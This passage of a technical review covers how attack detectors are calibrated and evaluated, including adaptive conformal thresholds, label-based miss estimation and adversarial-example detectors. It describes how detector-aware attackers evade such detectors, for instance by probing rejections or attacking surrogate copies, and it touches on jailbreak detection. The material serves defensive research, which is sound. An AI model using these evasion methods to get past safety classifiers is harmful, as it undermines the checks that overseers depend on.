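The goal of flagging half of all inputs suits a test set in which half are attacks. In a service with 100 attacks among a million inputs a day, ZEDD would keep lowering the threshold to meet that goal until it reached the cap. Even if the cap held exactly, ZEDD would flag about 30,000 benign inputs a day, and no more than one flag in 300 would be a real attack. The mixture would then have little influence on the threshold, which would effectively be a fixed percentile of the benign curve.

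ZEDD also needs a clean version of every text it checks. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 produced these by rewriting each injected email without the attack. A live system would need an extra language model call to do this for every incoming email, whether or not it contained an attack. The reported running time of under eight minutes for the whole test set, or about 9 milliseconds per pair, doesn't include generating the clean versions.

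## The case for thresholds corrected by labelled feedback

Suppose the share of inputs that score above a threshold rises overnight from 1% to 3%. The threshold should go up if ordinary traffic has changed, but stay where it is if an attack campaign has started. The scores can look identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only scores cannot respond correctly to both. Researchers who favour labelled feedback conclude that a sound update needs some labels, meaning verdicts on whether particular inputs were benign.

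Labels also resolve the dilemma of whether to add flagged scores to the calibration set, because the detector can add the scores of false alarms and leave out those of attacks.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès introduced the best-known rule of this kind in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). They designed it for forecasts that give a range of values. The rule widens the next range if the true value fell outside the last one, and narrows it if the value fell inside. In a detector, the error that corresponds to falling outside the range is a false alarm.

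Let a be the target FPR and a(t) a working level that starts at the target. At step t, the threshold is the score that a share a(t) of the calibration scores exceed. When the label of a benign input arrives, the rule updates the level:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the detector flagged the benign input and 0 if it let the input through, and g is the step size. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.00495, which raises the threshold. A benign input that passes raises the level by 0.00005, which lowers the threshold slightly. It takes 99 passes to cancel one false alarm, so the level holds steady only when the detector flags one benign input in 100. If benign scores rise, false alarms become more frequent and push the threshold up until the false alarm rate returns to 1%.

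The rule's long-run guarantee has a short proof. First, a(t) can never leave the range from −g to 1 + g. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so the detector flags nothing, err(t) is 0 and the level rises. Above 1, the detector flags everything, so err(t) is 1 and the level falls. Each step is smaller than g, so the level cannot overshoot either end by more than g. Second, adding up the updates over T labelled benign inputs gives

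a(T+1) − a(1) = g × (T × a − number of false alarms).

Dividing by gT shows that the actual FPR differs from the target by (a(1) − a(T+1)) / (gT). Since a(T+1) stays within its range,

|FPR − a| ≤ (max{a(1), 1 − a(1)} + g) / (gT).

For a target and starting level of 1%, a step size of 0.005 and 100,000 labelled benign inputs, the bound is 0.995/500, or about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all of this gap is below the target because the level starts close to the bottom of its range. The same equation puts the FPR between 0.80% and 1.003%.

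The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so the bound holds even for a hostile stream if the labels are correct. However, it covers only false alarms, and a detector can meet it and still miss attacks. In the example, three false alarms in quick succession lower the level from 0.01 to −0.00485. The threshold is then infinite, so every attack gets through, whatever its score, until about 97 benign inputs have passed. Reducing the step size to 0.0005 would make such gaps much rarer but loosen the bound to about 2 percentage points. Gibbs and Candès mostly avoided this problem because their target was 10%, so a step size of 0.005 was small by comparison.

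They tested the rule on forecasts of how much 12 stock prices would fluctuate from day to day. Over moving two-year periods, the adaptive version's error rate stayed about as close to the 10% target as random variation allows. With a fixed level, the error rate strayed far from the target for several stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

### Good averages can hide bad weeks

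A detector that raises no false alarms for nine weeks and flags 10% of benign inputs in the tenth has an average FPR of 1%. In a service with a million inputs a day, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day in that tenth week. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) explains that methods guarantee only the average error rate because guaranteeing the right rate at every step requires assumptions about the data that the average does not need.

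El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, therefore also report the largest gap between the error rate and its target over any window of k consecutive steps. Their windows have 100 or 250 steps, which suits their target of 10%. A detector with a target of 1% would need longer windows, since 100 benign inputs should produce only one false alarm on average.

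Another criticism is that the rule may never find the right threshold and may instead swing between too strict and too lax, with the errors cancelling out. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, acknowledge this objection to their earlier method and trace much of the problem to the step size. A large step follows changes quickly but makes the threshold swing, while a very small one leaves the threshold almost fixed. The best size depends on how fast the data change, which nobody knows in advance.

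Their newer method, DtACI, runs eight copies of the rule in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and uses a weighted average of their levels. Each copy's weight depends on how far its recent levels were from the ones that would have put each input exactly on the threshold. At a target of 1%, the penalty for a given distance is 99 times as large if the copy raised a false alarm as if it didn't. Older results count for less, so a copy with a large step can gain most of the weight soon after an abrupt change.

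In simulations, DtACI did slightly worse than two rivals when the data did not change, because its step size never reaches zero. It did better when the data changed abruptly. One rival, AgACI, gives old and recent results similar weight and kept a large step size long after the data had stabilized. DtACI also has a guarantee for any stretch of a chosen length. The guarantee depends on how much the ideal level moves during that stretch. However, with constant settings, DtACI's long-run average may miss the target slightly, though Gibbs and Candès found the bias too small to matter in their examples.

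A simpler variant stores no scores and updates the threshold directly, raising it by g × (1 − a) after an error and lowering it by g × a otherwise. Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, tested it on forecasts with a target error rate of 10%. The actual error rate was 10.8% under gradual change and 12.4% after abrupt changes. On fewer than 600 steps of daily bicycle rental data, the error rate reached 22.7%, compared with 13.3% for a method that used the whole history and needed far more computation. They also found that reducing the influence of old data on the forecasting model mattered more than the choice of threshold rule. This suggests updating a detector's scoring method as well as its threshold.

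### Estimating misses with human labels

Adaptive conformal inference controls false alarms, whereas Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) control misses in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*. They use a detector of unfamiliar inputs, such as a brain scan showing a disease absent from the model's training data.

They reverse the usual terms for attack detection, calling an accepted anomaly a "false positive" and an accepted ordinary input a "true positive". Their 5% limit on the FPR is therefore a TPR of at least 95% in the terms used here, and a TPR of 90% in their results is an FPR of 10%. Their scores are also higher for more ordinary inputs. All results below use the earlier definitions, with higher scores for anomalies and "miss rate" for the share of anomalies accepted.

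A fixed threshold can miss many anomalies. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that detectors on a public benchmark missed between 32% and 91% of anomalies when their thresholds flagged 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

The 2024 method begins by flagging every input. A person labels each flagged input and, once the detector starts accepting some, also labels a random share p of those (p = 20% in the experiments). Without this sample, the system would get no labels for the anomalies it accepts.

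An anomaly found in the sample stands for others that nobody checked, so it counts 1/p times, or five times when p is 20%. For example, suppose people find 90 anomalies among the flagged inputs and two among the sampled ones. The two count as ten, so the estimated total is 100 and the estimated miss rate is 10%. For any other threshold λ, the system can reuse the same labels:

estimated miss rate = Σ w_u × [s_u ≤ λ] / Σ w_u.

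Here s_u is the score of anomaly u, the bracket is 1 if λ would let it through and 0 otherwise, and w_u is 1 for an anomaly that the detector flagged or 1/p for one from the sample. Yamada and colleagues use this form. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased when the divisor is the true number of anomalies, including accepted ones that nobody checked. That number is unknown in a live system, but the sum of the weights is an estimate of it.

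An unbiased estimate can still be too low by chance, so the method adds a safety margin:

margin = 0.5 × √((c/N) × [ln ln(0.75 × c × N) + ln(1/δ)]).

N is the number of anomalies found so far, and δ is the allowed chance of failure, which was 20% in the experiments. The factor c equals 1 − b + b/p², where b is the share of those anomalies that came from the sample. In the example, b is 2/92 and c is about 1.5, so the few sampled anomalies add noticeably to the uncertainty. The system then chooses the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate plus the margin is at most 5%. A higher threshold would flag fewer ordinary inputs but might push the miss rate above 5%.

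The margin has to hold at every step and for every candidate threshold at once, because the system keeps choosing a new threshold from the same data. Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that a formula of this form, with larger constants, gives such a margin when the distributions are stable. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, the margin from their formula falls to 5 percentage points after about 16,600 anomalies, compared with about 330 for the version above. That version's constants come from simulated coin tosses, so the proof doesn't cover it.

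### What the feedback experiments found

Vishwakarma and colleagues first used 100,000 simulated scores in two groups, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 and with means 11.5 apart. The table shows how many inputs the detector needed before it could accept any, and how many before its miss rate came within 2 percentage points of the 5% limit.

| Share of inputs that are anomalies | Inputs before the first acceptance | Inputs until within 2 points of the limit |
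|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 70,559 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 39,864 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 26,435 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 9,004 |

In every row, the first acceptance came after about 354 anomalies. A service with 100 attacks among a million inputs a day would take three and a half days to receive that many, and people would have to label every input until then.

In the image tests, CIFAR-10 photos were the ordinary inputs. At first, the anomalies were handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. After 50,000 inputs, they changed to photos from other datasets that look more like CIFAR-10. While conditions were stable, the adaptive threshold kept the miss rate below 5%. A fixed threshold and an adaptive one without the safety margin did not.

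When the anomalies changed, the miss rate could exceed the limit until enough new labels arrived. Vishwakarma and colleagues shortened this period by using only the most recent anomalies. They also tried restarting the method when it detected a change, which means flagging everything again. With a window of 5,000 anomalies, the method detected the change early, but the margin was too wide for the best threshold. A window of 10,000 worked better. At 100 attacks a day, that window would cover 100 days, so the threshold would adapt to new kinds of attack very slowly.

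ASAT also updates the score. It trains a small two-layer network on features the image classifier has already computed, using the anomalies people have found and a stored set of ordinary images. Training minimizes the share of ordinary images flagged plus 1.5 times the share of anomalies missed. ASAT retrains the network after every 100 new anomalies at first, and later after every 500 or 1,000. It adopts the new score only if that score clearly lets more ordinary images through. It sets the threshold as before, with a somewhat larger margin.

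When both methods started from the same standard score, ASAT eventually accepted over 40% more ordinary images than the method with a fixed score, while keeping the miss rate under 5%. When the anomalies changed, however, ASAT at first missed more of them because its score had become specialized to the old ones.

Yamada and colleagues also ran ASAT on simulated scores like those above, for 100,000 inputs, 20% of them anomalies. The last column of the table gives the lowest FPR any threshold could achieve within that limit on misses.

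| Limit on miss rate | Inputs before the first acceptance | Miss rate | FPR | Lowest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 0.20% | 50.4% | 28.9% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 4.23% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 672 | 9.03% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 209 | 19.00% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

ASAT kept misses within the limit in every row. The FPRs are far above the 1% or less that a busy service needs, mainly because the two groups of scores overlap. With a 5% limit on misses, ASAT used 36,235 labels when people checked 5% of accepted inputs and 59,535 when they checked 40%. The FPR was about 13% in both cases, so the extra labels barely helped in stable conditions.

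The proof for ASAT covers a more cautious variant, which sets the threshold for each new score using only inputs that arrived after training. The experiments reused the training data to set the threshold. Their good results are evidence that this works in practice, but the guarantee does not cover it.

Neither paper's experiments included inputs designed to get past the detector or mislead the people labelling them. The anomalies were unfamiliar images or simulated scores. The results support the method of estimating misses, but they do not show how well it would work on perturbed images or jailbreak prompts.

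### Labels as overhead

Computing these updates takes very little time, but labelling can cost far more than the detector. In the service described earlier, a detector with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90% flags about 10,090 of the million daily inputs and accepts the other 989,910. Labelling every flagged input and 20% of accepted ones requires about 208,000 labels a day. If each takes 30 seconds, that is about 1,730 hours of work, or 217 people working eight-hour days. Before that, the initial period, when every input is flagged, would require about 3.5 million labels and 29,500 hours.

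Checking fewer accepted inputs saves labour but makes the estimate nearly useless when attacks are rare. If people labelled one in every 1,000 accepted inputs, they would label only about 990 a day. The detector misses ten attacks a day, so the sample would include a missed attack about once every 100 days, and that one would count as 1,000 missed attacks.

Controlling the FPR takes much less work. Only ten of the 989,910 accepted inputs are attacks, so the operator can treat all accepted inputs as benign with hardly any error and label only the flags. The flags need labels because counting them all as false alarms would let attacks push the threshold up. Labelling them takes 84 hours of work a day at an FPR of 1% (10,090 labels) and about five hours at 0.05% (about 590 labels). Labelled feedback is therefore a realistic way to control false alarms when attacks are rare, but using it to control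 misses takes a great deal of labelling.

A cascade could further reduce the human work by using the second check's verdicts as labels for the first, but any mistakes in those verdicts would also affect the first check's threshold.

### Late, wrong and missing labels

By the time a label arrives, the detector may no longer be using the threshold that the label corrects. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that this delay can make the threshold overshoot, because the detector makes several more decisions before the effect of an update shows. As a remedy, it proposes averaging the errors whose labels arrive together. If one day's labels arrive over several days, each update uses only a matching fraction of the full step.

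The effect of delay on the guarantee depends on how the rule handles late results. El Halabi and Brandt study a version in which each result updates the level used a fixed number of steps later. This splits the stream into interleaved sequences whose levels are updated separately, and the bound grows in proportion to the delay. A delay of ten inputs would widen the gap in the earlier example from 0.2 to 2 percentage points.

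Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, describe a version with a single threshold that uses each label as soon as it arrives. Its bound is

gap ≤ B/(gT) + (d + 1)/T,

where scores range from 0 to B and d is the longest delay, counted in inputs. The delay now adds to the bound instead of multiplying it. For a service with a million inputs a day, an hour's delay is about 42,000 inputs. With B = 1 and g = 0.005, the bound is 4.2 percentage points after one day, which is useless for a target of 1%, but 0.14 points after 30 days.

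These bounds describe only the average. El Halabi and Brandt's simulations suggest that the damage from delay also depends on how long past errors remain informative. A delay of ten steps matters little if conditions persist for 100 steps, but a lot if they change every few steps.

Wrong labels can badly distort control of the miss rate, even when they barely affect control of the FPR. Both feedback papers assume that the experts are always right, and Yamada and colleagues list this as a limitation. Suppose reviewers in the million-input service mistake one benign input in 1,000 for an attack. The effect on FPR control is negligible, because they still recognize 99.9% of false alarms. But among the 198,000 accepted inputs that they check each day, they would report about 198 benign inputs as attacks, along with two real attacks. Each report counts five times, so the estimated miss rate would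 be about 91%, although the true rate is 10%. The system would then lower its threshold until it flagged nearly everything.

Some labels never arrive, often because reviewers can keep only a limited number of cases open. Wang and Simeone choose at random which cases to follow and for how long, and give more weight to results they were less likely to obtain. They show that the error can shrink as fast as it would if reviewers followed every case, even if the number of open cases grows only with the logarithm of T/d. For the hour's delay and 30 days above, that logarithm is about 6.6. Their experiments covered medical images, question answering, image classification and wireless communication, but not attacks.

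The detector can also choose which labels to request. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much worse such a method can do in total than the best fixed threshold. If labels can arrive up to n inputs late, the paper handles the delay by running n copies of the method in turn. This multiplies the bound by the cube root of n, which is 10 for a delay of 1,000 inputs.

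Weighting works only if the chance of getting each label is known. It is known when the system selects cases at random, but not when labels come from users who appeal against a refusal. Many people whose benign requests the detector refused would leave without appealing, so the system would undercount its false alarms and keep the threshold too low.

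## The case that detection fails against attackers who know the detector

Sceptics, above all the security researchers Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Florian Tramèr, argue that detection rates are weak evidence of security if the attackers in the test did not know about the detector. These attackers may leave avoidable traces, and a detector that looks for those traces will do well only until attackers start to remove them. A fair test therefore has to let the attacker optimize against the classifier and the detector together.

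Their other argument is based on Tramèr's proof that detecting attacked images and labeling them correctly are almost equally hard if computing time is ignored. Anyone who doubts that a classifier is robust should therefore have similar doubts about a detector. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier.

### Ten detectors tested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all of these. The test images were MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photos.

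Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, because the original tests used weak attacks. One detector, a second neural network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from two simple attacks. Against the stronger C&W attack, its best version caught 81% at an FPR of 28%.

Some of the signals were quirks of the dataset. One detector checked for unusual activity in the patterns that normally vary least between images. This worked on the digits only because the border pixels of a benign digit are almost always black and the attacks changed them slightly. CIFAR-10 photos have no such border, so the signal disappeared. Another detector flagged images whose final-layer values were unlike those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images were more typical by this measure than the originals.

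None of the ten defences withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by distortion, the distance between the original image and the attacked one. One defence retrained the digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images and caught 98.5% of attacks by the zero-knowledge attacker. The perfect-knowledge attacker succeeded against it every time, with an average distortion of 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the undefended classifier.

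Keeping the parameters secret hardly helped. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a copy of the defence on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images also fooled the real system 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same method needed without the defence.

The most effective of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked ran the classifier about 30 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the predictions varied. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it failed on 60% of images, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. That attack needed about five times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10, though people still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken, but running the classifier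 30 times per image is a lot of computation for a check on every input.

If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt failed, the detector would have seemed fairly robust. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. They advised developers to test against the strongest known attacks and against attackers who know the detector, and to report the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

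### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

The 2017 study left open whether a better detector might succeed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) addressed this question with a proof that applies to any detector.

A system that can flag an image instead of labeling it is robust on a benign image x at distance e if it labels x correctly and either flags or correctly labels every other image within distance e of x. Distance can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

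Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that always gives a label. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most e/2 to produce the image x′. The new classifier then works in two steps:

1. It runs the detector on x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector flags x′, the classifier searches all images within e/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

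If the detector accepts x′, the label is right because x′ is within e of x, where the detector never accepts an image and mislabels it. If the detector flags x′, the search is bound to find something, since x itself lies within e/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, z. But z is at most e/2 from x′, and x′ is at most e/2 from x, so z is at most

e/2 + e/2 = e

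from x. The detector accepted z, and it correctly labels every image that it accepts within e of x. The label of z is therefore the right label for x.

A detector robust at distance e yields a classifier robust at distance e/2, and the classifier's error rate under attack is no higher than the detector's. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

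The new classifier is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the search tried only three values for each, it would have to run the detector on about 10^1,466 images. Quicker search methods might miss the images the detector accepts, because a neural network's output depends on its input in a complicated way.

The proof also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at distance e/2 can be used to build a slow detector that is robust at distance e. The detector flags any image within e/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. It also flags benign images on which the classifier is not robust, so it may raise many false alarms.

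The proof matters less if slow robust classifiers are easier to build than fast ones, because a good detector might then exist even though nobody can build a good fast classifier. Tramèr cannot rule this out, but he knows of no way to make a classifier more robust by using more computation when it is in use. A shortage of training data seems to be the bigger obstacle, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but not on new ones. The proof's construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so Tramèr concludes that a very robust detector should be as surprising as a very robust classifier.

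### What the proof implied for published detectors

Tramèr used the result to check whether published detection rates were plausible. He first converted them into a lower bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − FPR − miss rate − the classifier's error on benign images.

Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for instance, reported a false positive rate of at most 20% and a miss rate of at most 19% on CIFAR-10, for a classifier with a 5% error. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distance of 4. By the proof, the detector could then be turned into a slow classifier that would have a robust accuracy of 56% at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% at that distance.

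Of the 14 detectors he checked, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best ones available. One of them was feature squeezing, whose results on ImageNet implied a robust accuracy of at least 67%, while the best classifier had 54%. It is much more likely that the 12 detection rates would drop under better attacks than that a dozen teams had made a breakthrough in robust classification, because most of the teams had tested only fixed attacks and other researchers later broke many of the detectors. The check treats every result as a claim about the worst case, so it does not count against a team that claims only to catch particular attacks.

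Systems with mathematically proven robustness fit the theory closely. One such classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. A detector with the same kind of guarantee reached 37% at 8/255. Flagging inputs thus seems to double the perturbation that a system can withstand, which is a real advantage but much smaller than the standard detection rates suggest.

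### RLT and BEYOND against detector-aware attackers

Tramèr's check would have raised doubts about RLT, the detector that tests whether a classifier's layers fit together. Against an ordinary PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, RLT missed 0.73% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at an FPR of 5%, and the classifier mislabelled 7.51% of benign images. By Tramèr's bound, these rates imply a classifier with 86.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best one in Tramèr's comparison had 79%.

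Yun and colleagues then tested an attack designed to cause a wrong label and lower RLT's score at the same time. The ranges in the table cover three ways of balancing the two goals. The figures include only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

| FPR | Robust accuracy, RLT with a standard classifier | Robust accuracy, RLT with an adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
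| 5% | 20.7–23.4% | 93.3–93.6% |
| 10% | 26.0–32.9% | 93.4–94.5% |
| 25% | 44.5–54.3% | 94.0–95.4% |
| 50% | 68.5–74.8% | 96.3–97.3% |

With a standard classifier, more than three-quarters of the attacks succeeded at an FPR of 5%. Even when the detector flagged half of all benign images, at least a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. A service that needs an FPR well below 1% would let even more attacks through.

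BEYOND, the detector that relies on a large external encoder, did worse, with a robust accuracy of 19.5% at a false positive rate of 25%. The weakness is therefore not simply a result of using a detector that needs little compute.

Under Orthogonal-PGD, a standard attack for testing detectors, BEYOND did better than RLT at a small perturbation limit but worse at a larger one. At a false positive rate of 5% and a limit of 0.01, BEYOND had a robust accuracy of 88.4% and RLT had 75.4%. At 8/255, about three times as large, BEYOND fell to 13.8% and RLT to 33.7%. Four older detectors in the same test had 0%.

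RLT does seem to make the attacker's task harder. On 1,000 successfully attacked images, Yun and colleagues compared the pixel changes that would best push the classifier towards a wrong label with those that would best lower the recovery score. The two directions conflicted on 99.8% of the images. Combining RLT's two scores also helped. Robust accuracy under Orthogonal-PGD was 33.7% with both scores and about 17% with either alone. But most attacks still succeeded, and Yun and colleagues note that they have not tried stronger ones.

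The results with an adversarially trained classifier are the best evidence for detection in this setting. A plausible explanation is that fooling a robust classifier uses up most of the permitted perturbation and leaves little for evading the detector. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), which introduced BEYOND, also recommended pairing it with an adversarially trained classifier. At an FPR of 25%, BEYOND reached 93.2% with such a classifier, only one or two points behind RLT, but it was at least 25 points behind with a standard classifier. The choice between the two detectors therefore matters much less than the robustness of the classifier.

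In the separate test described at the start, RLT and an adversarially trained classifier together reached only 83%, compared with 93% here. Two less robust classifiers, with robust accuracies of 7% and 13% on their own, reached 77% and 75% with RLT. The 93% figure leaves out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which may explain part of the gap.

The 93% seems high but believable under Tramèr's check. If the adversarially trained classifier labels 85% of benign images correctly, the attack fails on 93% of those, or 79% of all images. Up to 5 points of that may be images that the detector flags even without an attack, so robust accuracy at 8/255 would be 74% to 79%. That is no higher than the 79% that the best classifier achieved at 4/255.

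### A detector for commercial image services

*Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer detector for third parties who can see only a commercial service's labels and confidence scores. It builds on the observation that attacked images often lie close to a decision boundary, so a little noise changes their label. In one example, noise of strength 0.1 changed the attacked image's label, while the original kept its label until the strength passed 2.4.

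Ordinary random noise can also spoil the parts of a benign image that the classifier needs. The detector, Falcon, therefore shapes the noise to fit each image. An autoencoder rebuilds the image, and the difference between the original and the rebuilt version becomes the noise pattern. This difference consists mostly of fine detail, which is also where much of an attacker's perturbation lies. A second small network chooses the strength σ of the noise. During training, it minimizes

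1/σ + 0.1 × (distance between the noisy image and the original),

so the first term pushes the strength up and the second holds it down. Both networks learn only from benign images.

Falcon then sends the original and the noisy image to the service and computes

score = label change + (1 − cosine similarity of the confidence scores),

where the label change is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. If the label stays the same and the similarity is 0.9, for example, the score is 0.1. If the label changes, the score is at least 1.

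The check takes about 0.2 seconds and two queries. On six commercial services, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Falcon caught 78% to 96% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. That FPR represents five false alarms on only 100 benign images. An older method that adds random noise about 1,000 times caught 59% to 76% of attacks at an FPR of 11% to 15%. On one service, it took 700 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 seconds for Falcon.

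Shen and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge of the detector and the classifier. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Images | Ordinary PGD | PGD that also targets Falcon | Orthogonal-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 99.0% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 93.1% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
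| Faces of celebrities | 92.5% | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, with Falcon trained on only 10 | 82.3% | 52.9% | 51.9% |

On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the share of attacks that Falcon missed rose from 7% to 40% when attackers knew how it worked. Shen and colleagues conclude that Falcon maintains its accuracy against such attackers, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Falcon still did far better than some older detectors. Feature squeezing caught 0.1% of Orthogonal-PGD attacks, and MagNet caught 1.3%.

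The attacks also appear to have been weaker than they could have been. When Shen and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 75/255, Falcon's AUROC fell only from about 0.91 to 0.88. The higher limit lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 29% of its range. Tramèr's proof shows that robust detection at 75/255 would imply robust classification at about 37/255, but the best CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison had only 44% robust accuracy at 13/255. A stronger attack would therefore probably lower Falcon's detection rates further.

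### Attackers with less than full knowledge

Defenders of detection reply that few real attackers know so much. Shen and colleagues point out that people who attack a commercial service usually cannot see its model. NIST's example of phishing pages supports this, since the people who made them mostly used simple tricks. A detector that fails against the best-informed attackers may still stop most of the attacks a service receives.

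This reply holds as long as attackers remain uninformed about the detector. But the limited-knowledge attacker of 2017 needed only the detector's general design and similar training data, not its parameters. An operator who relies on secrecy must therefore also hide the type of detector, which is difficult if the method is public.

Another reply is that detection can be worthwhile even if it only makes attacks take more effort. Distortion is a poor measure of that effort, because a larger perturbation doesn't hinder an attacker if nobody notices it. The time and number of queries an attack needs are better measures. Red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final cascade, and it took them 30 hours. That would deter some attackers but not a determined group.

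Tramèr's proof also applies less well to language models. It assumes that an attacked input stays within a fixed distance of a benign one and should get the same label, but a jailbreak prompt does not have to resemble any benign prompt. Even for images, Tramèr notes that the proof does not directly cover adversarial patches, such as stickers on a road sign, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality.

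The sceptics' advice about testing still applies to language models. No proof rules out a robust jailbreak detector, but a high detection rate on a fixed set of prompts does not show that a detector is robust.

### Comparing successive queries

Most attacks that use only a model's answers send it many almost identical images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner, proposed looking for such sequences. Carlini and Wagner, though sceptical of detection, helped start a new line of detectors, which they said offered "renewed hope" against attackers who can only query the model.

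These detectors store past queries and compute a new query's anomaly score as its similarity to the closest stored ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that the system rejects the query or bans the account if this score exceeds a threshold.

The 2019 version used a neural network to describe each image and measured the average distance to the 50 most similar images from the same account. Attackers could get around it by opening more accounts. The comparisons also took a lot of computation. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the 2019 version cleared its record after every detection for this reason, and it had been implemented only for small images.

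Blacklight, the detector from the 2020 paper, needs much less computation. It rounds the pixel values, turns segments of the image into short codes called hashes, and keeps 50 per image. Two nearly identical images share many hashes. Looking up a match takes about the same time however long the record is, so Blacklight can use one record for all accounts. It rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. For a service with a million inputs a day, the record would hold 50 million hashes if the operator cleared it daily.

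Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that Blacklight reduced the success rate of standard query-based attacks to 0%. Blacklight's developers had calculated that an attacker who waited each day for its record of past queries to clear would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

Feng and colleagues then tested attacks that adapt to the detector. An attacker can learn something from each rejection about how similar queries can be before the detector rejects them. With this information, the best versions of six known attacks raised the success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. They worked against four query-history detectors, including Blacklight, with a realistic number of queries. Modifying the detectors in several ways did not help much.

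This result weakens the reply that attackers usually don't know the detector. The attackers in these tests did not know which detector the service used, or whether it had one, but they learned enough from its responses to evade detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also reports an attack that evaded Blacklight.

Query-history detectors can also flag benign traffic. According to the 2026 paper, successive stills from a security camera may be flagged because they look alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both false alarms and evasion to comparing individual queries. Benign queries can be unexpectedly similar, and an attacker can make each query just different enough from the others to avoid being flagged. Requiring queries to be more alike before flagging them would reduce false alarms but make evasion easier.

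An attacker can avoid leaving a suspicious query history by preparing an image on a different model and submitting it once. Shen and colleagues note that query-history detectors fail completely against such images. The 2019 paper presented its method as an addition to other defences, and a detector that examines each image separately could cover this gap. However, that second detector would have to catch this kind of image, and an attacker who can copy its design can prepare for it too.

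## Whether the extra computation is small in practice

A detector that stops only uninformed attackers can still be worth running if it adds almost no computation. Most of the figures so far count operations or parameters, which can be a poor guide to the time and energy a detector uses on a real machine. For example, Alfano and colleagues' probe added less than 0.002% to the arithmetic of the model it guarded but cut the model's output by 4.8%. In timed tests, some detectors add only a few per cent to the running time on ordinary inputs, but the same detector can add many times more on a different model or during an attack.

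### Why operation counts mislead

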